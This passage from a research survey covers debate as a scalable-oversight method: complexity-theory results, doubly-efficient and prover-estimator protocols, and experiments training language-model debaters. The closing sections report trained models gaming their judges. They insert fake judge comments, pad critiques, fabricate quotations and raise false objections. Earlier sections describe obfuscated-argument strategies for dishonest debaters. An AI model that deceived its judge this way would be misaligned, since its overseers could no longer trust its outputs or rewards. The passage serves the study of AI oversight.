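4. Bob may ask a copy of Alice that has seen only her opening claim what one of the four cells contains. Alice loses if the copy's answer differs from hers.

Without the last step, Alice could invent four contents that fit together wherever Bob looked. But each copy knows only the opening claim and the cell it is asked about, so if the copies don't randomise, their answers form one fixed table. If no run ends in "yes", this table must contain a fault, and Bob names the cell where it occurs. Alice then either repeats the fault or contradicts her copy. If a successful run exists, Alice and her copies can all answer from the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order, and Bob finds nothing wrong.

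Alice and her copy act like the picker and the setter in the clause game, or like two suspects questioned in separate rooms. Complexity theorists call this a two-prover system. Without the redundant encoding, a judge who checked cells at random would not have a reasonable chance of noticing a fault, but Bob's part is to find it, and he can go straight to it because he knows how the copies would answer.

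If the copies randomize their answers, Bob can use the table of their most likely answers. This table must also have a fault. If Alice gives an answer that differs from the table, each copy contradicts her with probability at least 1/2 (for cells that hold a single bit). Bob can question several copies and show the judge any one of their answers. With ten copies, the probability that none contradicts her is at most 1 in 1,024.

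Debate with cross-examination can settle every question in NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute optimal play in it. This is proved without any unproven assumption. It is only a conjecture that cross-examination makes debate more powerful, since nobody has ruled out that PSPACE equals NEXP. Such debates may also be able to settle questions outside NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which sorts AI safety proposals by the classes they reach, notes that its proofs give only lower bounds. For example, if Bob's copies can be questioned too, the debaters can swap roles and settle questions in coNEXP.

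Cross-examination may also make training less stable. Barnes and colleagues believe the resulting game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. The teammates face the same problem as the forgetful shooter, and a secret shared signal would solve it.

Newer forms of debate don't yet include this technique. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether prover-estimator debate can bring back counterarguments, and perhaps add cross-examination, without losing its protection against confusing arguments.

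A judge who pays the AI systems separately could in theory learn even more. Chen, McCauley and Singh, in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, study systems that each maximise their own payment, and so are neither teammates nor strict opponents. If the systems respond to differences in payment that are only polynomially small, the judge can answer exactly the questions in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NEXP}}$, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm could answer with a subroutine for NEXP, where each call may depend on earlier answers. A team with a shared payment might lie in response to one call to earn more on later ones. With separate payments, the judge can make it profitable to answer each call correctly, regardless of the others. Since this class contains NEXP, predicting how such systems will play is also provably infeasible.

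### Games without lotteries

Li and colleagues showed in 2025 how the complexity of problems about pure strategies changes when the input is a set of rules instead of a tree. Problems solvable in time polynomial in the size of the tree become PSPACE-complete, NP-complete problems become NEXP-complete, and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems become complete for $\mathrm{NEXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$. This last class contains questions of the form "is there an exponentially long $x$ such that for every exponentially long $y$ a check succeeds?", where the check takes time polynomial in the length of $x$ and $y$.

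The polynomial-time cases that can be solved by going through the tree depth first need only polynomial memory, even though the tree is exponentially larger than the rules, because the algorithms never store more than one line of play. The linear program for games with perfect recall and lotteries cannot save memory this way, so those games become EXP-complete. In the NP-complete cases, a pure strategy still proves a "yes", but it now has to list a choice for each of exponentially many information sets.

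The table compares these results with Feigenbaum's for players who may randomise. It gives the complexity of deciding how much the player can guarantee in a game with chance moves.

| What the two sides see and remember | Lotteries allowed | Pure strategies only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have perfect information | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both have perfect recall, but not both have perfect information | EXP | NEXP |
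| The player forgets, the opponent has perfect recall | NEXP | NEXP |
| The opponent forgets, the player has perfect recall | coNEXP | $\mathrm{NEXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ |
| Both forget | At least as hard as NEXP and coNEXP | $\mathrm{NEXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ |

In every row except the first, the general problem has been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the first row, that conclusion depends on an unproved assumption. Without chance moves, the pure-strategy problem is PSPACE-complete if the player has perfect recall and NEXP-complete if not. The opponent's recall does not affect this.

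These classes hardly depend on how the rules are written. Li and colleagues prove that the problems are hard even for compact Boolean games, where each move sets one yes-or-no variable. They prove matching upper bounds for a much more general format, in which the programs that define the game may run for exponential time as long as they use polynomial memory. Any format between these two has the same complexity, so describing a debate in a different one wouldn't make the general problem easier.

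Making every move public doesn't remove the difficulty either, at least for pure strategies. This matters for debates in which each side has private evidence but everyone hears the arguments. *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, by Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, studies games in which chance first picks a world, each player learns something about it, and all later moves are public. When complexity is measured in terms of the size of the game tree, these games are as hard to solve as those with hidden moves.

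One of their proofs uses a guessing game on a network. Chance picks a link and shows it only to player 1, who names a point aloud. Player 2 then guesses the link. Player 1 gets 1 if the point is an end of the link and the guess is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1's pure strategy always names an end of the link and uses $p$ different points across the network's $E$ links. Player 2 can be right about only one link for each point named, so player 1 wins with probability $1 - p/E$. In a triangle, player 1 needs two points to cover the three links and wins a third of the time. In a star with five links, player 1 can name the centre every time and win four times in five.

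Player 1 wants to use as few points as possible, because player 2 learns something about the link from each additional one. Finding the smallest set of points that touches every link is NP-hard. The game has no hidden moves and only two turns after the chance move, so all the difficulty comes from player 1 having to move publicly without revealing too much about the link.

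## Finding winning arguments with limited computing time

The hardness results for games given by their rules concern perfect play in every debate that the rules allow. Using a debate to supervise AI systems takes less than that. It helps to separate three costs:

- the judge's cost, in time and in questions that people have to answer;
- the honest debater's cost, meaning the computing time that a debater with the right answer needs to win against any opponent;
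- the cost of solving the whole game, meaning finding the best move at every position.

A debate's game tree can be vastly larger than the amount of computation an honest debater needs to win. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 payments add up to a certain total, and Bob disputes it. In the halving debate, the judge looks up a single payment after ten rounds. If each subtotal Alice states can be any of a million numbers, the game tree has about $10^{63}$ leaves. But an honest debater on either side only has to add up the payments once, keeping the subtotals, which takes 1,023 additions. Honest debaters never misstate a subtotal, so they don't need to work out the best move after doing so.

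The theorem that debate can settle every PSPACE question limits the judge's computing time but not the debaters'. If the debate is about an algorithm that runs for $10^{301}$ steps, an honest Alice has to know what its memory contains halfway through. No computer could work that out, but a dishonest Alice can make something up.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that require little work from both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Ideally, the number of human judgements should stay the same however long the computation is.

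The debate is about a computation of $T$ steps, which might be a plan written in English. Some steps are routine operations, and others ask for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The debaters predict these judgements from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks real people. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step of the computation.
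2. Bob names one step whose result, he says, doesn't follow from the earlier results it uses.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else, asking a person if the step calls for a human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct.

If Alice's answer is right, she can write down the true computation, and Bob has no error to point out. If her answer is wrong, her record must differ somewhere from the true computation. Bob runs the computation himself and points out the first difference. Everything before that step is correct, so that step must be wrong.

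Each debater runs the computation once, which takes $O(T \log T)$ time. The factor $\log T$ comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The judge needs $O(\ell \log T)$ time and at most one human judgement, where $\ell$ is the length of a question to a person.

For example, suppose the question is whether most of the sound studies on caffeine found that it helps students learn. The plan is to start a count at 0, skip any study with a serious flaw, add 1 for each sound study that found a benefit and subtract 1 for each that didn't. The answer is "yes" if the final count is positive. Alice wants the answer to be "yes", so she passes off a flawed study as sound.

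| Study | Found a benefit? | Seriously flawed? | True count | Alice's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Bob challenges Alice's judgement of study 3. The judge asks a person about that study, learns that it is flawed and rules against Alice. If Alice had admitted the flaw but still raised the count to 1, Bob would have challenged the count instead, and the judge wouldn't have needed to ask anyone.

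Judges who have to read everything the debaters write can use the halving debate instead. With 1,024 studies, this takes ten rounds and still requires at most one human judgement. The judge's time is $O(S \log T)$, where $S$ is the memory the computation uses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two debaters because the classical results for a single debater do not hold in general when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-system protocols for such computations.

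### When people give different answers

In practice, people disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice states a probability for each judgement, for instance a 3/4 probability that a person would call study 3 seriously flawed. The debaters then go through the computation step by step and draw each answer at random with the probability Alice stated.

Neither debater can be trusted to make the draw alone, so each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is uniformly random if at least one debater is honest, because the copies can't see each other's numbers. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares their answers with her probability. If Bob never stops the debate, its final result stands.

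Small errors in the probabilities can add up. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if people approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract. If every approval is certain, a "yes" is certain too, but if each approval has a probability of 0.999, the chance of a "yes" falls to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number $K$, such that changing every judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. $K$ is about 1,000 for the contract, but about 1 for a computation that picks one of the 1,000 judgements at random and gives it as the answer.

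The honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can bring this close to 1. Honest play takes $O(K^2 T\log T)$ time, and the judge needs $O(K^2)$ human judgements. This saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$, so it doesn't help with the contract. The constants are also large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

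### How few bits the judge can read

The judge can also read very little. As the previous section described, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that $\log_2 M + 3$ bits are enough if the judge's check is a circuit with $M$ gates. They also give a protocol that needs fewer bits for shallow circuits. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0. At an AND gate that she says is 0, she points to an input that she says is 0. At an OR gate that she says is 0, Bob points to an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per level and one bit of the question. For a circuit that tests whether 1,024 bits are all 1, the judge reads 11 bits, compared with 13 in the other protocol.

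In both protocols, an honest debater only has to evaluate the circuit once, which takes little computation if the circuit is small. The general result for PSPACE questions, by contrast, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

It would be hard to prove that judges of such debates must read much more. A proof that the judge must read at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits for some NP problem with $n$-bit inputs would also prove that every circuit for that problem needs at least $8n$ gates. Despite decades of work on circuits, the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite was about $5n$ gates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts calls to human judgement instead of bits, and looks for a protocol that needs as few calls as possible for each individual question.

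### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate is seriously limited because Alice must be able to write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. In a recursive debate, Alice doesn't have to write it all out. She splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that one, and so on, so the judge sees only one branch of the argument.

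In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest strategy, found in experiments with human debaters, that defeats such debates. The dishonest debater makes a long argument with a small number of flaws that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

In the standard example, Alice claims that $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. She splits the possible factors up to $\sqrt N$ into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor of $N$. A standard test quickly shows Bob that $N$ is not prime without revealing any factors, so he knows that one of her two subclaims is false. But if he could always tell which one, he would find a factor after about 1,024 rounds of halving, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. If he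 guesses, he has to be right about 1,024 times in a row.

Backward induction still gives Bob a win in this game, because a winning choice exists in every round. But it assumes that the players find their best moves, and that assumption fails here. Bob could locate the error in the caffeine debate by rerunning the computation, but in this game he would have to try up to $2^{1024}$ possible factors.

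The judge can't simply reject long arguments whose flaws nobody can find, because an honest argument may look the same. A dishonest critic can always claim that the honest argument contains a flaw somewhere. Checking individual steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is honest, because almost every step in the dishonest one is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the prime example would cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. They were more worried about ordinary questions. They could use a simple recipe to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats this many times. Unless the debater ends up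 defending something true, they now have many plausible false claims to argue from.

One paper concludes that if debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the claims with a written proof that a fast randomised algorithm can check. This is a severe restriction, since experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step.

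### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's task. Instead of finding the flaw, he estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate with $d$ levels runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
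2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the rules determine whether it would make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that, and if she said "about right", nothing.
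5. Alice picks a subclaim as the next current claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and Alice's payoff is calculated in the same way from that judgement.

The last payoff has weight 1, and each earlier payoff has $1/\rho$ times the weight of the next, where $\rho$ is fixed in advance. Alice also receives $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's initial probability. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's.

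A small example shows how this handles obfuscation. Let $d = 1$ and $\rho = 10$, and suppose that a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are. Exactly one is false, nobody can tell which, and Alice answers "yes". Bob gives "yes" a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. Bob has given each subclaim a probability of 0.9 of being true. If Alice picks one and says that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her expected gain is 0.

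Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates. Alice gains 0.1 every time. If Bob had given the correct answer a probability of 1, she would have gained only 0.01. So Bob does best by giving accurate estimates, and Alice gains more on average from a correct answer than from a false one that neither side can refute, even though a single debate may look the same in both cases.

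### Stability and the theorem

The example also shows why the weights must grow, since Bob was completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 off on each subclaim. A claim is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's correct answer with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A proof that needs all of its 1,200 steps has $\rho = 1{,}200$, because a single error in an unknown place invalidates it. If 800 of 1,200 studies support a drug, at least 200 of the 800, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to destroy their majority, so $\rho = 4$. The same holds for any number of studies with this two-to-one split.

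The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

however much computing power Bob has. And for every strategy of Alice's, honest or not, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

His reply takes $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ operations for questions of length $n$, counting each run of Alice's strategy as one operation. The limit on Alice's payoff holds even if her argument is unstable. Instability can therefore make a correct argument fail, but it doesn't let a false one succeed on average.

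The theorem uses a leader-follower equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob replies to it. The order matters here because Bob's strategy is built from Alice's, though it wouldn't matter in a zero-sum game if the players had unlimited computing power and could randomize their strategies. Training would therefore update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

To see why Alice answers correctly in such an equilibrium, measure payoffs in units of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Honest play earns her at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, if the conditions on her arguments fail for only a small share of questions. If she answers a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions wrongly, Bob can hold her to $1 - \gamma + \epsilon$. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of their best reply by up to $\epsilon$, so

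$$1-\gamma+2\epsilon \;\ge\; 1-3\epsilon,$$

and Alice is wrong at most a fraction $5\epsilon$ of the time.

The proof starts with uniform estimates for Bob and corrects them repeatedly. Whenever a test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the procedure shifts them in the direction that the test reveals. After a limited number of corrections, no such test works any more. The procedure requires the truth as an input, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a good reply of limited size exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

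The bounds also allow only a narrow range of practical parameter values. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before the payoffs provide a useful signal, so $\rho$ has to be small. Exploring one branch saves work only if $\rho$ is well below $q$, but the factor $2^{3q}$ already exceeds a billion for ten subclaims.

### Objections to the protocol

Beth Barnes praised the mathematics in an earlier version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but doubted that it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original problem was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. The protocol requires stability, so it rejects those honest arguments too, and Barnes thought it didn't solve the original examples. Irving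 agreed with her assessment.

How serious this problem is depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving state that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, through a form of majority vote. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether people can tell that it is independent. The 2026 version suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use the estimates only for empirical subclaims.

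Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that it would fail if Alice were much stronger. Charlie Steiner argued that if people consistently misjudge some claims, Alice can steer the debate towards them, and Bob then loses whether he predicts the truth or the biased judgment. Irving agreed that this is a major problem, and added that such biases would give wrong results even if people checked every branch of the argument.

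The main theorem of the 2025 version was also wrong, because that version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Do trained debaters play well?

These theorems cover every possible opponent, while an experiment covers a few trained opponents on a sample of questions. Experiments can test the assumptions that the judge checks steps correctly, that debaters can predict human judgements, and that training finds strong replies, but they can't confirm or refute the theorems themselves. Good average performance wouldn't contradict the hardness results either, because those require only that some debates be hard.

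The largest test so far comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution in at most 150 words. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that called it correct, and Bob's was the remaining share.

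| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate improved peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and her accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising. This matters when nobody knows the true answers, because the developers then can't tell when to stop training.

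To find out whether the debaters had stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and they didn't seem to be cycling through strategies.

As with the poker programs, this result doesn't show how close the debaters were to optimal play. A stricter test would freeze one debater and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Another experiment in the paper suggests that Bob could have been a better critic. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

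A debater can also get better at this game without becoming more honest. In early runs without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default teach debaters to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

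Other studies report mixed results on how much a critic helps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which self-play on reading-comprehension questions raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which involved no training, found that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

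In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover-estimator debaters on questions about long texts. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models didn't learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 even though it could read the text.

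Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't automatically lead to strategies that training can find. They argue that this failure is structural and not a matter of scale, though they don't regard it as refuting the theory. Their evidence that the failure is structural is thin, because they used small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts, and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Training barely changed the smallest prover, so the experiment never came close to the equilibrium that the theorem describes.
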